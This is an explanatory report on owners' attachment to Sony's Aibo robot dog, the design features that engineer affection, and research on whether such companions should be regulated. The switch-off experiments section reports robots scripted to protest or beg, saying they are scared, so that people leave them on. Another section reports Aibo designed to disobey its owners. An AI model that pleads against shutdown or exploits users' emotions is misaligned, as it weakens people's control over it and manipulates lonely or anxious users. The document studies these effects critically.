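# Emotional attachment to robot pets such as Aibo, and whether engineered affection in AI companions should be limited

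## What is Aibo, and what argument is built on it?

Aibo is a small robot dog that the Japanese electronics company Sony first sold in June 1999. The name is short for "Artificial Intelligence Robot" and sounds like the Japanese word for a pal or partner. Sony dropped the line in 2006, brought it back with a new model in 2018, and said in June 2026 that sales in Japan would end once stocks ran out. People buy Aibo for companionship, not housework. Some owners grew so attached to their robots that, after Sony stopped repairing them, a Buddhist temple held funerals for the broken ones. Some writers see this attachment as an early warning about machines designed to win affection, and conclude that rules should limit how companies design or sell such machines.

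### The models, their prices and their sales

The first Aibo, the ERS-110, went on sale online on June 1, 1999. Sony offered 3,000 in Japan at 250,000 yen each and 2,000 in the United States at $2,500, according to Kids Web Japan's *Robotic Dog Expresses Joy, Sorrow* (1999). The Japanese batch sold out in 20 minutes. In its launch announcement, Sony called Aibo an autonomous robot that could express emotions, learn, and act partly "according to its own judgement".

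Many versions followed, some metallic and silver, others round-faced and more like a bear cub than a dog. Prices also fell, and Sony (2002) announced a $599 model that looked like a bulldog or pug. Sony sold more than 150,000 of these early robots, according to *In Japan, robot dogs are for life*, Suzuki's (2015) report for the news agency AFP. By 2006 the company was in financial trouble and cancelled what Suzuki calls a "somewhat frivolous luxury". The early robots ran their software from a memory card in the body, so owners needed Sony for parts and repairs but not for daily use.

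That changed with the ERS-1000, which went on sale in Japan in January 2018. It is about 30 centimetres long, moves along 22 axes, and has two small screens for eyes. It also uploads a record of its daily life to Sony's computers, where software uses the record to shape what Sony (2018) describes as a unique personality for each robot. This is an example of server dependence, which means that a product needs its maker's computers to work. The dependence may be only partial, since Sony describes the online service as necessary for "full functionality" and does not specify what a disconnected Aibo can still do.

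In Japan, Aibo cost 198,000 yen before tax in 2018. The Japanese site OPENERS listed the basic plan for its online service at another 90,000 yen for three years, or 2,980 yen a month, bringing the entry price to about 288,000 yen. An optional three-year care plan added 54,000 yen. American buyers paid $2,899 for a bundle that included three years of service, which Fortune (2018) noted was about the price of a sought-after purebred dog. An industry analyst told the magazine that Aibo was "a novelty product" and that Sony had never meant it to sell like a television.

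The newer Aibo sold 20,000 units in its first six months, and Sony has declined to give a total since. With the earlier 150,000, that makes at least about 170,000 robots over the product's whole life. Aibo is well known, but few people own one, and those who do were willing to spend a good deal of money on a robot dog.

### An ordinary day with one

An ERS-1000 runs for about two hours on a charge and then needs about three hours on its charging station. Between charges it wanders around the home, walks up to people, recognises familiar faces, and responds to praise, a smile or a scratch on the head. Its owner can play with it using the included pink ball, teach it a trick, or use the "My aibo" phone app to look at pictures its camera has taken and feed it virtual meals and treats. Sony (2024) calls owners "parents" and refers to their "parenting style" in its announcement of a new colour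 for the American market.

*Aibo the robot dog will melt your heart with mechanical precision* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018) describes a reviewer's two weeks with an Aibo. The reviewer listed things it could not do, including going for a walk, jumping into a lap, playing music and answering questions as a smart speaker would. The reviewer still "fell for it", and so did almost everyone who met it.

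Hideko Mori, a 70-year-old in Tokyo who had lived with an early Aibo for about eight years, told Suzuki that she enjoyed her conversations with it and found it far more convenient than a real puppy. It needed no food, and when it cocked its leg, it made a tinkling sound but left nothing on the floor. Gillian Burns, a self-described shy person whom Euronews (2019) interviewed, valued her Aibos partly because they gave her something to talk about with other people. In Japan, the robot has appealed especially to older people and people who cannot keep a live animal, according to Kyodo News' *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan* (2026).

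### Where the product stands in late 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1999 | Sony sells the first 5,000 Aibos in Japan and the United States |
| 2006 | Sony ends the line |
| March 2014 | Sony closes its repair service for the early models |
| January 2018 | The ERS-1000 goes on sale in Japan; American sales follow later that year |
| September 2023 | Sony starts a programme to rehome Aibos whose owners can no longer keep them |
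| June 25, 2026 | Sony says Japanese sales will end when stocks run out |
| November 27, 2026 | The Associated Press reports that all Aibos are sold out and out of production |

The last two entries are not fully consistent. In June, Sony attributed the decision to a "review" of its business and said it would continue marketing the robot in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). An AFP story, CP24's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy ‘aibo’* (2026), put the American price at more than $3,000 and said Sony sold Aibo in no other country. Five months later, the Associated Press story, ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026), described Aibo robots as "all sold out and no longer in production". It did not discuss the American market separately or mention any announcement that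 sales there had ended.

The November report is later, and its wording covers every market, so Sony has most likely stopped making the ERS-1000. New ones are surely no longer available in Japan and probably not in the United States, though an American seller could still have a few.

Sony said in June that it would continue to provide repairs, replacement parts, technical help and the online plans that store each robot's memories. *索尼宣布AI机器狗aibo ERS-1000将在日本停售* (2026), a report from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, also lists the phone app and the optional care plan. Sony told AFP that "the aibo business will continue", but did not name a future product. It also repairs and upgrades robots that owners have given up and places them in hospitals and other facilities. One is at a university hospital near Tokyo, where a doctor told the Associated Press that it helps persuade reluctant children to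 let him examine them. As of December 2026, the ERS-1000 is discontinued but still supported, and Sony has not announced when support will end.

### Fondness, attachment, dependence and harm

Aibo is the best-known robot pet. A robot pet is sold mainly for company, is built to look and act like an animal, and speaks little or not at all. The last of the early Aibos could talk a little, so they are borderline cases. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI designed or used for a continuing personal relationship. A general-purpose assistant can become one for someone who talks to it every evening as a friend.

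Engineered affection refers to features designed to make people feel fond of a product or feel loved by it. Big eyes make a robot easy to like, while trotting over when its owner comes home makes it seem to like the owner back.

Describing an owner's feelings requires precise terms, because it is easy to slip from a mild one to an alarming one. Fondness means liking the robot and enjoying having it around. Someone can be fond of an Aibo and still sell it next month. An affectional tie is a lasting, emotionally significant bond with one particular figure, with distress at separation. An owner with such a tie would be upset if the repair shop returned a different robot of the same model.

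Psychologists use "attachment" more strictly than most people do. They mean a lasting tie to a particular figure whom a person seeks out for comfort when threatened, and whose presence gives the person confidence to explore. A small child's tie to a parent is the usual example. An owner might badly miss a broken Aibo without ever having turned to it when frightened. That bond would be an affectional tie rather than an attachment.

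Dependence here means that losing a product or continuing to use it harms how a person functions or gets on with others. Daily use over many years is not dependence if the owner's life goes on well. Harm is the broadest of these terms because it also includes wasted money, lost privacy and grief. An owner who mourns a robot for a month and then carries on as before has been harmed without being dependent.

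### The argument for limits

Euronews described a group of companies betting on robots whose purpose is "simply to make us love them". The Philadelphia Inquirer's reviewer, charmed as he was, warned that affectionate robots could manipulate people as well as comfort and teach them. It is a short way from there to a case for regulation, which goes like this:

1. Owners form strong bonds with robot pets.
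2. The design of the robots produces those bonds.
3. The bonds make owners dependent, or expose them to a painful loss.
4. The maker controls the product that the owner has bonded with, and profits from the bond.
5. Other AI companions, including chatbots, share these features.
6. So rules should limit how makers design such products, or how people may sell and use them.

The claim about strong bonds (1) is about how many people feel something and how strongly they feel it, so striking individual cases cannot settle it. One Japanese fan wrote on the social network X of having been "in a daze" since Sony's June announcement, but the post doesn't show whether most owners felt that way or one in a thousand did. Testing the claim requires surveys and interviews that reach ordinary owners, including those who have put their robot away, and measures that can distinguish between fondness, an affectional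 tie and attachment.

Whether design is responsible (2) is a question of cause. The head of Sony's North American electronics business said in 2018 that Aibo was "designed to connect with its owners on an emotional level". This shows what Sony intended, but not that the design causes the attachment, since people also grow fond of cars and old coats that nobody designed to inspire affection. The right evidence would come from experiments in which researchers change one feature, such as whether the robot responds to touch, keep everything else the same, and see whether people's feelings change.

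The step to dependence or loss (3) makes two claims that need different tests. To show dependence, a study would have to follow owners over time and compare them with similar people who have no robot, because lonely people may be more likely to buy one. A single survey that found owners lonelier than average could not show whether the loneliness or the robot came first. Exposure to loss is easier to establish. It requires evidence that owners cannot control how long the robot keeps working and that they suffer when it stops. The obvious period to study is the years after Sony closed its repair service.

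The evidence for the maker's control and profit (4) is in contracts, price lists and engineering. Sony's American terms, for instance, make owners responsible for any fees to continue the online service after three years, "if offered", and allow network services to change or stop at any time. Showing that the maker profits from the bond takes more evidence. A company that earns its money on the initial sale has less to gain from an owner's growing affection than one that charges a monthly fee, so it would help to know whether fonder owners keep paying for longer or buy more.

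The extension to other companions (5) is an argument from analogy, so its strength depends on whether they share the features that make people attached to Aibo. Aibo costs thousands of dollars, has a body and hardly speaks, while a chatbot has no body and does little except converse. Findings about Aibo may apply well to chatbots if the bond comes from responsiveness or the sense of being recognised, but they may be of little use if it comes from touch and movement. Judging this premise therefore requires the experiments about design and studies that compare the two kinds of product directly.

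The conclusion (6) does not follow from the other five claims, even if they are all true. Living dogs also win strong affection and then die, but few people would restrict dogs for that reason. The argument needs an ethical judgment that the risk is serious enough, or the maker's conduct wrong enough, to justify overriding buyers' choices. It also needs evidence that a given rule would reduce the harm without taking away too much of what owners like Mori and Burns value.

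The right kind of rule also depends on which harm matters most. If it is dependence, the natural target is the design that draws people in. If it is loss, a better fit might be a continuity duty, a proposed obligation on makers to keep a companion working or to end it with notice and help. This duty would not require makers to make the robot less lovable.

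## How does a robot pet draw affection from its owner?

A robot pet wins affection with an appealing body, well-timed reactions and behaviour that suggests feelings and a will of its own. Sony's engineers wanted these effects and wrote about them openly. It is harder to establish whether these features cause owners' feelings. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers asked people to switch off a robot or showed them one being mistreated.

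### What Sony's designers intended

Sony worked out part of the early Aibo's behaviour with the roboticist Arkin at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Moving Up the Food Chain*, Arkin described "the illusion of life" as a principal goal of such robots and wanted them to encourage emotional bonding. The developers also had a commercial reason, because they believed consumers would more readily accept a robot that could express emotion.

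The software tracked internal needs, such as hunger and thirst, as numbers. While these stayed within set limits, a value for pleasantness was high. A second value, arousal, depended on a daily rhythm and on unexpected events, and a third, confidence, depended on how certain the robot was of what it had recognised. The three values put the robot in one of six emotional states: happiness, anger, sadness, fear, surprise or disgust. That state and what the robot sensed around it determined what it did next. An Aibo could therefore treat the same ball differently on two occasions, and an owner who couldn't see the numbers might conclude that its mood had changed.

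Masahiro Fujita led Sony's work on Aibo's artificial intelligence. In *エンターテインメントロボットAIBOの開発* (藤田, 景山 et al., 2003), he and his colleagues wrote that a combination of features gave users the impression that Aibo had instincts and emotions, and encouraged them to empathise with it. These features were a large stock of movements, partly random behaviour, a model of instincts and emotions, learning from the owner's reactions, and gradual "growth".

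Sony's chief executive, Kazuo Hirai, made bolder promises for the 2018 model. He spoke of "robots capable of building loving relationships with people" (Fortune, 2017). He also said that Aibo would learn to return its owners' affection and that "when it feels loved, it will show even more love", according to Computer & Automation's *Details about the robot dog 'Aibo ERS-1000'*.

Sony planned for Aibo to draw affection, but some of the response came from the owners themselves. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, by the anthropologists White and Katsuno (2021), reports that Sony aimed the first Aibo at male technology enthusiasts in their thirties and was surprised when women in their fifties and older took to it as well.

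### Shape, approach and touch

The simplest feature that draws affection is a babyish shape. In the 1940s the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks prompt adults to care for the young. Aibo has a rounded head and puppy-like proportions, and its eyes can appear to blink and close. "If you want some emotional attachment, you want a cute shape," an executive at a company that makes more forbidding four-legged patrol robots told ABC News.

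Aibo's appeal depends on how it behaves as well as how it looks. It approaches people without being called and finds their faces with a camera in its nose. Owners can feel chosen when it looks at them and walks up to them.

Arkin's laboratory wrote an equation for this kind of behaviour, borrowing from research on infants who stay close to their mothers. The strength of a robot's pull towards a chosen figure, A, is:

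A = N × α × D × φ(C)

N is the greatest pull that an ordinary bond exerts, and α is the quality of the bond. D is zero when the robot is close and grows with distance, up to a limit. The last term, φ(C), grows as the robot's "comfort", C, falls, so an uncomfortable robot stays nearer. The laboratory tested the equation on a research robot with a tree as its attachment figure. Arkin suggested that the idea could help pet robots bond with people, but did not say that Sony had put it into Aibo.

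Owners can respond to a robot pet by touching it. Aibo has sensors on its head and back, under its chin and on its paws, and Sony's *Help Guide* says that it takes petting as a compliment and a tap on the back as a scolding. But Aibo has a hard shell, and two other Japanese robots make better use of touch. LOVOT, a wheeled robot from the company Groove X, has a soft, warm body and raises its arms for a hug. Moflin, made by the electronics company Casio, is a palm-sized ball of fur that wriggles and chirps when someone holds it. It has no legs and can do very little else, which suggests that its makers expected most of its appeal to come from being held.

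### Timing, and the appearance of a will

Aibo's reactions look like responses to its owner because of their timing. It looks delighted just after she strokes it, smiles or says "good boy", and sad just after she says "bad dog". A toy that wagged its tail at random would soon seem mechanical.

When Aibo's early engineers added speech recognition to the second main model, they did not give it a synthetic speaking voice. It replied with sounds that copied only the loudness and pitch of the owner's speech. 藤田 and colleagues explained that this kept the exchange smooth without leading people to expect too much of its speech recognition. An owner who hears her own intonation repeated may feel understood, even though the reply carries none of her meaning.

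If Aibo always obeyed, it would seem like an appliance. The anthropologists White and Katsuno recount that Sony's engineers playfully rewrote the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics for it. Asimov's second law requires obedience, but Sony's required the robot to "attend to and love its owners". A new third law let it occasionally say nasty things, though it had to listen patiently to its owner's chatter. White and Katsuno consider this disobedience fundamental to Aibo's "sense of life", the engineers' term for its lifelike quality.

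Sony also tells owners of the newer Aibo that it may not do as they say because "it makes its own decisions", and that this is why its bond with people matters so much. The framing is clever because speech recognition fails fairly often in a noisy room, and people who would call a speaker faulty for ignoring a command see the same behavior in a puppy as a sign of character.

Sony also limits owners' control over Aibo. In 2019 it gave them tools to program new actions, but The Robot Report noted that they could not change Aibo's emotions, character or mood, and was not sure why. Whatever Sony's reason, Aibo's affection would probably mean less to owners if they could adjust it themselves.

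### Growth, recognition and need

Aibo's character appears to develop. The early software had four stages, from infancy to adulthood. Owners of the last early model could start with an adult or raise what Sony's *AIBO M3 Basic Manual* (2005) calls "a newborn puppy". The current model takes about three years to mature, depending on how its owner treats it, and may turn out "clingy" or "wild". It cannot mature without Sony's paid online service. Sony bundled three years of that service with American sales, although there is no evidence that it deliberately matched the two periods.

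A robot pet that develops over time gives its owner a history with that particular robot. A replacement might look identical, but it would not have learned the same tricks or spent the same years with the owner. This shared history could encourage selectivity, a preference for one partner over an equivalent replacement.

Face recognition also draws affection, because it makes the robot seem to prefer its owner. Fortune reported that the current Aibo can recognise up to 100 faces and responds better to people who have petted it. It learns faces without help, and sooner the more often it sees them. The 2005 model would call its owner's name if it had not seen her face for a while.

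Finally, robot pets draw affection by appearing to need care. In the 1990s Cynthia Breazeal, a pioneer of sociable robots, gave a laboratory robot drives, emotions and facial expressions so that people would treat it as a caretaker treats an infant (Breazeal, 1998). The robot's expressions were meant to show people what to do next, as an infant's distress shows its caretaker.

Sony gave the 2005 Aibo a "love instinct", alongside instincts to search, move, recharge and sleep. Sony says the current model has a "desire for your affection", which makes it perform tricks for attention and whimper when left alone. Yet Aibo can walk to its charging station unaided, and its owner could ignore it for a week without harming it, so its apparent need for affection is almost entirely a display.

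When Sony (2019) added virtual meals for Aibo to its phone app, it explained that they cost coins. Owners can earn coins by signing in at certain intervals or during special events, and those who run out can buy more if they want to feed Aibo more often. The meals do not charge the robot's battery. The coins are inexpensive compared with the robot, but selling them lets Sony earn money directly from owners' wish to look after Aibo.

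Some owners do see these behaviours as Sony hoped. Miyazawa and Yoshie (2026), in *Emotional Engagement and Well-Being in Japanese Households Through Aibo*, interviewed five people who had owned an Aibo for more than a year. The owners took sudden wandering, or a pause "as if thinking", as signs of individuality, and many felt that the robot needed them and responded to their care. But the researchers recruited active owners through social media and personal contacts, so the sample left out people who had grown bored and put their Aibo away.

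### An owner comes home

Aibo uses several of these mechanisms together when it greets someone at the door. Sony added this feature in a software update (Ubergizmo, 2020).

1. **Teaching the place.** The owner takes Aibo to the front door and tells it that this is where it should go. It lowers its head and "sniffs" the floor, and a door icon appears on the map in her phone app. The sniff tells her that the robot has stored a location.
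2. **Hearing her return.** She opens the door and says "I'm home". Microphones pick up the phrase and help the robot work out where the sound came from.
3. **Going to the door.** The software recognises the phrase and selects the greeting. A camera near the robot's waist compares the room with its stored map, while distance sensors keep it from bumping into things.
4. **Greeting her.** The nose camera finds her face. Aibo moves its tail and ears, changes the expression of its eyes and makes a puppyish sound. She strokes its head, a touch sensor registers a compliment, and the robot looks delighted.
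5. **Learning her hours.** Over time, the software learns when she usually comes back. Aibo can then be waiting at the door before she arrives, or at least "that's the idea", as Engadget cautioned.

Sony has not published the rules that select each action in the current model, so the third and fourth steps are inferred from its description of the sensors and behaviour. The robot could carry out all the steps with a stored location, a phrase and a record of past arrivals, and would not need to miss anyone.

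The owner will probably infer that Aibo heard her, knew her and was glad. The first two are true in a limited sense, since software detected her voice and may have matched her face. Nothing in the sensors or the program can establish that Aibo was glad, but the inference is easy to make because a dog that did the same would probably be glad. She has every reason to know that the greeting is a programmed routine, since she taught Aibo where to greet her, but knowing this may not spoil it. The owners whom Miyazawa and Yoshie interviewed commonly took greetings at the door as signs of feeling.

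### Why people respond to a machine this way

One of psychologists' two main explanations is that people apply social rules to computers automatically, even when they know that a computer has no feelings. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued this in *The Media Equation* (1996). In one experiment from this line of research, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when that computer asked the questions than when they answered on another computer or on paper, as though they did not want to be rude to it.

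Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers*, directly repeated the study behind the original finding and found that people no longer treated the computer this way. She suggested that the effect may hold only for technology that is still new. If so, a robot dog could draw strong social reactions at first and weaker ones once it is familiar. The desktop result doesn't show that this happens with Aibo, though, because Aibo gives many more social cues than a desktop.

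Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On Seeing Human*, offered a theory of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human or animal feelings, intentions or character to a thing. They proposed three factors:

- **Available knowledge.** People understand an unfamiliar thing by using what they know about people or animals. Aibo's shape and movements bring dogs to mind.
- **The wish to understand and predict.** If a thing behaves unpredictably, giving it intentions helps to make sense of it. Aibo's disobedience and wandering invite this.
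- **The wish for company.** People who lack social contact look for it elsewhere, including in machines. Aibo's greetings and whimpers offer it.

The two accounts make different predictions about lonely owners. If social responses are automatic, the robot's cues should affect lonely and sociable people in much the same way, and any difference would have to come from something else, such as lonely people spending more time with the robot. The three-factor theory predicts that a lonely owner will see more of a mind in the robot than a sociable owner would, even if it behaves the same way with both.

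The second prediction has some support. *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) found that lonelier people attributed more humanlike qualities to gadgets, but that part of the work had only 20 participants. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci, 2016) found the link again among 178 people. It also found that anxiety about close relationships predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did, and that thinking about a close, supportive relationship reduced anthropomorphism.

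So the people most receptive to a robot's displays may be those who have the least company or worry most about losing it. However, the studies measured what people attributed to gadgets, not how much they loved them, and someone can attribute spite to a printer without becoming fond of it.

### Experiments on switching off and hurting robots

People may speak figuratively about a robot, so researchers have watched what they do when they have to act against one.

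Bartneck and colleagues (2007), in *"Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!"*, had 49 people play a game with iCat, a talking robot with a cat's face. The researchers varied how intelligently it played and how agreeable it was, then asked each person to switch it off by turning a dial, and the robot protested. People hesitated about three times as long with the intelligent, agreeable version as with the unintelligent, disagreeable one. Because the robot's body was the same in every condition, this is good evidence that its behaviour matters. However, hesitation is an ambiguous measure, since a person might pause out of sympathy or out of curiosity about what the robot will say next.

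Horstmann and colleagues (2018), in *Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interactants from Switching the Robot Off?*, tested how people respond when a robot pleads to be left on. They analysed results from 85 people who had completed tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot that was chatty and personal with some and businesslike with others. The researchers then told participants they could switch Nao off if they liked. Nao begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no plea.

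One sentence of begging changed what a sizeable minority of people did. They hesitated longest when the businesslike robot begged, perhaps because the outburst was so out of character. If affection were the whole explanation, they should have hesitated longest over the friendly robot. Surprise and confusion probably explain part of the result, and having permission to leave the robot on might also have contributed.

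Pleo, a toy baby dinosaur that moves and reacts to touch, is closer to Aibo. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2013) showed 41 people one video of a person treating a Pleo kindly and another of a person torturing it. The torture video produced stronger bodily arousal and more negative feelings, and viewers said they pitied the robot. Some participants had played with a Pleo beforehand, but this made no difference. Their distress therefore did not depend on a bond with the robot, and may have been closer to the discomfort of watching any cruelty.

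In 2014, the same team used brain imaging to compare 14 people's reactions to the treatment of robots and humans. Affectionate treatment of either produced similar patterns of brain activity, but violence towards a person seemed to arouse more distress than violence towards a robot. The sample was small, so the similarity is only suggestive.

These experiments support the claim that design affects how people treat a robot, at least over a few minutes. They are much weaker evidence about an owner's bond after several years, because most participants were meeting the robot for the first time and none stood to lose one they had lived with. Aibo's makers have also relied on subtler cues than a spoken plea. *On activating human communications with pet-type robot AIBO* (Fujita, 2004) reports that experiments and marketing data showed Aibo to be effective at activating human emotions, but this result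 comes from Aibo's maker and covers the robot as a whole rather than its individual features. A stronger test would be to turn off greetings or face recognition in some owners' Aibos and compare the owners' feelings a year later.

Some of a robot pet's appeal comes from the way people present it. In *Empathic Concern and the Effect of Stories in Human-Robot Interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked people to hit a small, insect-like toy robot with a mallet. People hesitated longer if the researchers had first given the toy a name and a backstory. Sony adds to Aibo's appeal in a similar way by calling it a "puppy", and owners add more when they choose a name. A rule that covered only sensors and software would not affect this part of the appeal.

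## How attached do owners become?

Some owners become fond enough of an Aibo to miss it while it is away for repair, or to insist on keeping that particular robot. These people probably have an affectional tie to it. Nobody has shown that any owner is attached to an Aibo in the strict sense of turning to it for comfort when threatened. Nobody has measured how common strong bonds are among owners, either.

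### What enthusiasts wrote online

The best-known evidence comes from people who discussed their robots on the internet. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 postings that members of Aibo discussion forums had written of their own accord. They sorted the postings by what each implied about the robot:

- 75% of the group wrote about Aibo as a piece of technology.
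- 49% described it as lifelike in some way.
- 60% gave it mental states, such as feelings or intentions.
- 59% wrote of social rapport with it, for instance as a companion.

The figures overlap, so at least 35% of the group must have written about Aibo both as technology and as something with a mind. These people knew what they had bought, and could discuss its battery in one posting and its mood in another.

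Few of the people who posted about Aibo gave it moral standing, for instance by writing that it deserved respect or had rights. The University of Washington's *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids best friend* (2002) mentions one enthusiast who wrote of caring about Aibo "as a pal", and also states that people "didn't believe" Aibo had rights. The postings don't establish this, because someone writing about a robot's tricks has little reason to mention its rights, even if they believe it has them.

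In *Social and moral relationships with robotic others?*, Kahn, Freier and colleagues (2004) drew on the forum study to argue that people respond to robots socially, quickly and powerfully, but that the relationship is psychologically impoverished, especially morally. Someone who feels rapport with a robot but no duty towards it can leave it in a closet while they go skiing for a weekend, which few people who love a dog would do to the dog.

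Owners might use some of this language about any gadget. A Swiss team tested this by taking 250 postings each from forums about Aibo, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and the iPad. They divided the postings into passages and found that 56.6% of the Aibo passages treated the device as if it were alive, compared with 11.7% of the Roomba passages and 2.2% of the iPad passages.

Roomba also moves around the house by itself, so movement alone cannot explain the gap. However, the team's method probably widened it. A passage counted if it used a name for the device or mentioned parts of its body, and Aibo has ears and paws, and its owners are invited to name it. About 70% of the Aibo passages dealt with technical matters. Only 19% expressed an attitude or feeling towards the robot, but that was more than twice the share for the iPad and over four times that for Roomba.

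Forum users select themselves, so their postings cannot show what share of owners feels that Aibo is a companion. Even if each of the 6,438 postings came from a different owner, that would be about one owner for every 23 early Aibos that Sony eventually sold. The postings are good evidence that some adults write about Aibo as a companion unprompted. They also show that Aibo attracts this language far more than a vacuum cleaner does, at least among people keen enough to join a forum about either.

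Attachment may also fade with time. In separate research, the Swiss team found that people used less social language about their Roombas as the novelty wore off and the robots became everyday tools. The same could happen with Aibo, but it would be hard to see on a forum because owners who lose interest stop posting. Forum customs also make posts hard to interpret. One member wrote that the robot had spent its birthday "dancing, talking and just being a superstar", which could express love, a joke shared by the forum, or some of both.

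### What children did with Aibo and a stuffed dog

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching what people do. For *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children* (2004), Kahn, Friedman and colleagues gave 80 children aged about three to six a session of around 45 minutes with an Aibo and a plush dog of roughly the same size and colour, varying which toy came first. The children played while an interviewer asked questions such as "Can AIBO be your friend?" and whether it was all right to leave the robot alone for a week. The team published a fuller account in 2006.

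The children answered similarly about Aibo and the stuffed dog. On average, 66% attributed mental states to Aibo and 64% to the stuffed dog. For social rapport, the figures were 76% and 82%, and for moral standing they were 63% and 67%. About a quarter said Aibo was alive, compared with a fifth for the stuffed dog.

The video recordings were very different:

| What the children did | Times with Aibo | Times with the stuffed dog |
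|---|---|---|
| Showed affection, such as petting, kissing or hugging | 294 | 310 |
| Tried to get a response, such as offering a ball and saying "Kick it!" | 683 | 180 |
| Inspected or explored it | 221 | 150 |
| Flinched or acted warily | 143 | 1 |
| Hit, squashed or threw it | 39 | 184 |
| Moved it about or made noises for it | 20 | 207 |

The children had to animate the stuffed dog themselves, but they expected Aibo to act. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the children were behaving much as they might with a live dog, which can also startle people. Sony's sensors and software changed what the children expected of the dog and how careful they were with it, but the children were no more affectionate towards Aibo than towards the stuffed dog.

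Two-thirds of preschoolers attributed a mind to a stuffed dog, so the 60% of forum users who wrote about Aibo's mental states may not have had an especially strong bond with it. Adults differ from small children, and the interviewer asked the children directly while the forum users chose their own subjects, but both results show how readily people use the language of minds and friendship. One session with an unfamiliar robot also reveals little about what a child would feel after a year with it.

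Comparing Aibo with a real dog is a much harder test than comparing it with a plush toy. In *Robotic Pets in Human Lives*, Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009) considered the preschool sessions alongside a study in which 72 older children spent time with Aibo and with a living dog. They found that most people in the Aibo research treated the robot as a technological object that also had some attributes of an animal. Because of this mixed view, which also appears in the forum postings, a simple count of people who "see Aibo as alive" or "see it as a machine" is rather uninformative.

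### Owners in Japanese households

Miyazawa and Yoshie interviewed five Japanese owners who had each lived with the current Aibo for more than a year. These owners are closer to the people the argument for limits is about. They described a temporary sense of loss when the robot went away for repair, and likened its absence to a stay in hospital. Some had named their Aibo after a pet that had died. Others owned several Aibos and described small differences in their personalities.

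These details are stronger evidence of a bond than cheerful language on a forum. An owner who feels a loss during repairs is reacting to a real separation, and one who gives a robot a dead pet's name has placed it, at least partly, in that pet's role. The interviews also showed that owners socialize through their robots. At an Aibo café event in December 2022, owners exchanged Aibo-themed name cards, and some owners took part in rallies and online groups. An owner who loses the robot may therefore lose some human company too.

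Five active owners can show that such feelings exist, but not how common they are. A survey of buyers drawn from Sony's sales records could measure how many still switch the robot on after three years and how many would care if it broke.

### What would count as attachment

Miyazawa and Yoshie took the owners' sense of loss as a sign of the depth of their "attachment". In ordinary speech that is fair enough. Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist who helped to found attachment theory, set a higher standard. She first described an affectional bond, which has five features:

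1. It lasts.
2. It is with a particular figure, and nobody else will do as a substitute.
3. It matters emotionally.
4. The person wants to stay near the figure or in contact with it.
5. Involuntary separation causes distress.

An affectional bond counts as an attachment only if its object also provides security, both as a safe haven to turn to under threat and as a secure base from which to explore.

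Two researchers at the University of Warwick have turned these criteria into a test for robots. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, ask four questions about a person and a robot. (This Khan is not the Kahn of the forum and preschool studies.)

- Is there a tie? It should outlast the first few weeks of novelty, matter to the person, lead the person to seek contact, and cause distress when something interrupts it.
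- Is the tie selective? The person should prefer this robot to a matching one, ideally an identical unit whose only difference is that the two have no history together.
- Does the robot regulate the person's body or emotions? It might reduce the rise in stress hormones during a difficult task, for example.
- Does the robot provide security? The person should seek it out under threat, or explore more when it is available.

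The answers lead to one of six verdicts:

| Verdict | What the evidence must establish |
|---|---|
| Attachment | A tie, selectivity and security |
| Affective social bond | A tie, selectivity and regulation |
| Affiliative preference | A tie and selectivity |
| Affectional tie | A tie, with selectivity untested |
| Non-specific regulation | An effect on the body or emotions that may not depend on this particular robot |
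| No relationship to classify | No tie, often because the encounter was too short |

Khan and Blagrove use "affectional tie" in a weaker sense than Ainsworth. Her definition requires that a replacement would not do just as well, but they apply the term before anyone has checked this. They call a bond that has all five of her features an "affiliative preference".

The procedure also separates "not met" from "not tested". If nobody has checked whether owners run to Aibo when frightened, the answer is unknown. A verdict therefore describes how much researchers have established, and an owner's actual bond could be stronger.

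### Putting Aibo owners through the procedure

The preschool study falls under "no relationship to classify" because a single session cannot show a lasting attachment, however gently the children stroked the robot. Forum postings are not enough either, because they can show that Aibo matters to their writers but not how long the feeling lasts or what the writers do when the robot breaks.

The Japanese households provide stronger evidence of attachment. Their owners had kept the robot for over a year, used it daily, said that it mattered to them and felt a loss when it went for repair. If their accounts are accurate, that is enough to show an emotional tie. Nobody offered them an identical Aibo with no memory of their home, so we don't know whether they would have accepted a replacement. Owners may notice that two Aibos have different personalities and still be willing to exchange one for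 the other.

The strongest evidence of attachment to Aibo comes from owners of the early models. After Sony closed its repair service in 2014, some of them paid an independent firm to keep their own robots running. Khan and Blagrove treat this as choosing a particular robot over a working replacement, and classify it as "affiliative preference". They draw on Knox and Watanabe's interviews with owners and the repair firm, and on a questionnaire by Ichikura and colleagues, in which irreplaceability emerged as one of five aspects of owners' bonds with the current model. In the published work they examined, they found selectivity explicitly established only for the repaired Aibos.

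Repairing a robot is more convincing evidence of attachment than calling it a pal, because repairs cost money. But it is slightly weaker evidence than Khan and Blagrove suggest. They describe the owners as passing up newer models, but Sony did not release one until January 2018. For almost four years after Sony's repair service closed, the realistic alternative was a second-hand robot that might soon need repairs itself. People also repair expensive watches and bicycles that they could replace, sometimes out of sentiment and sometimes because it is cheaper.

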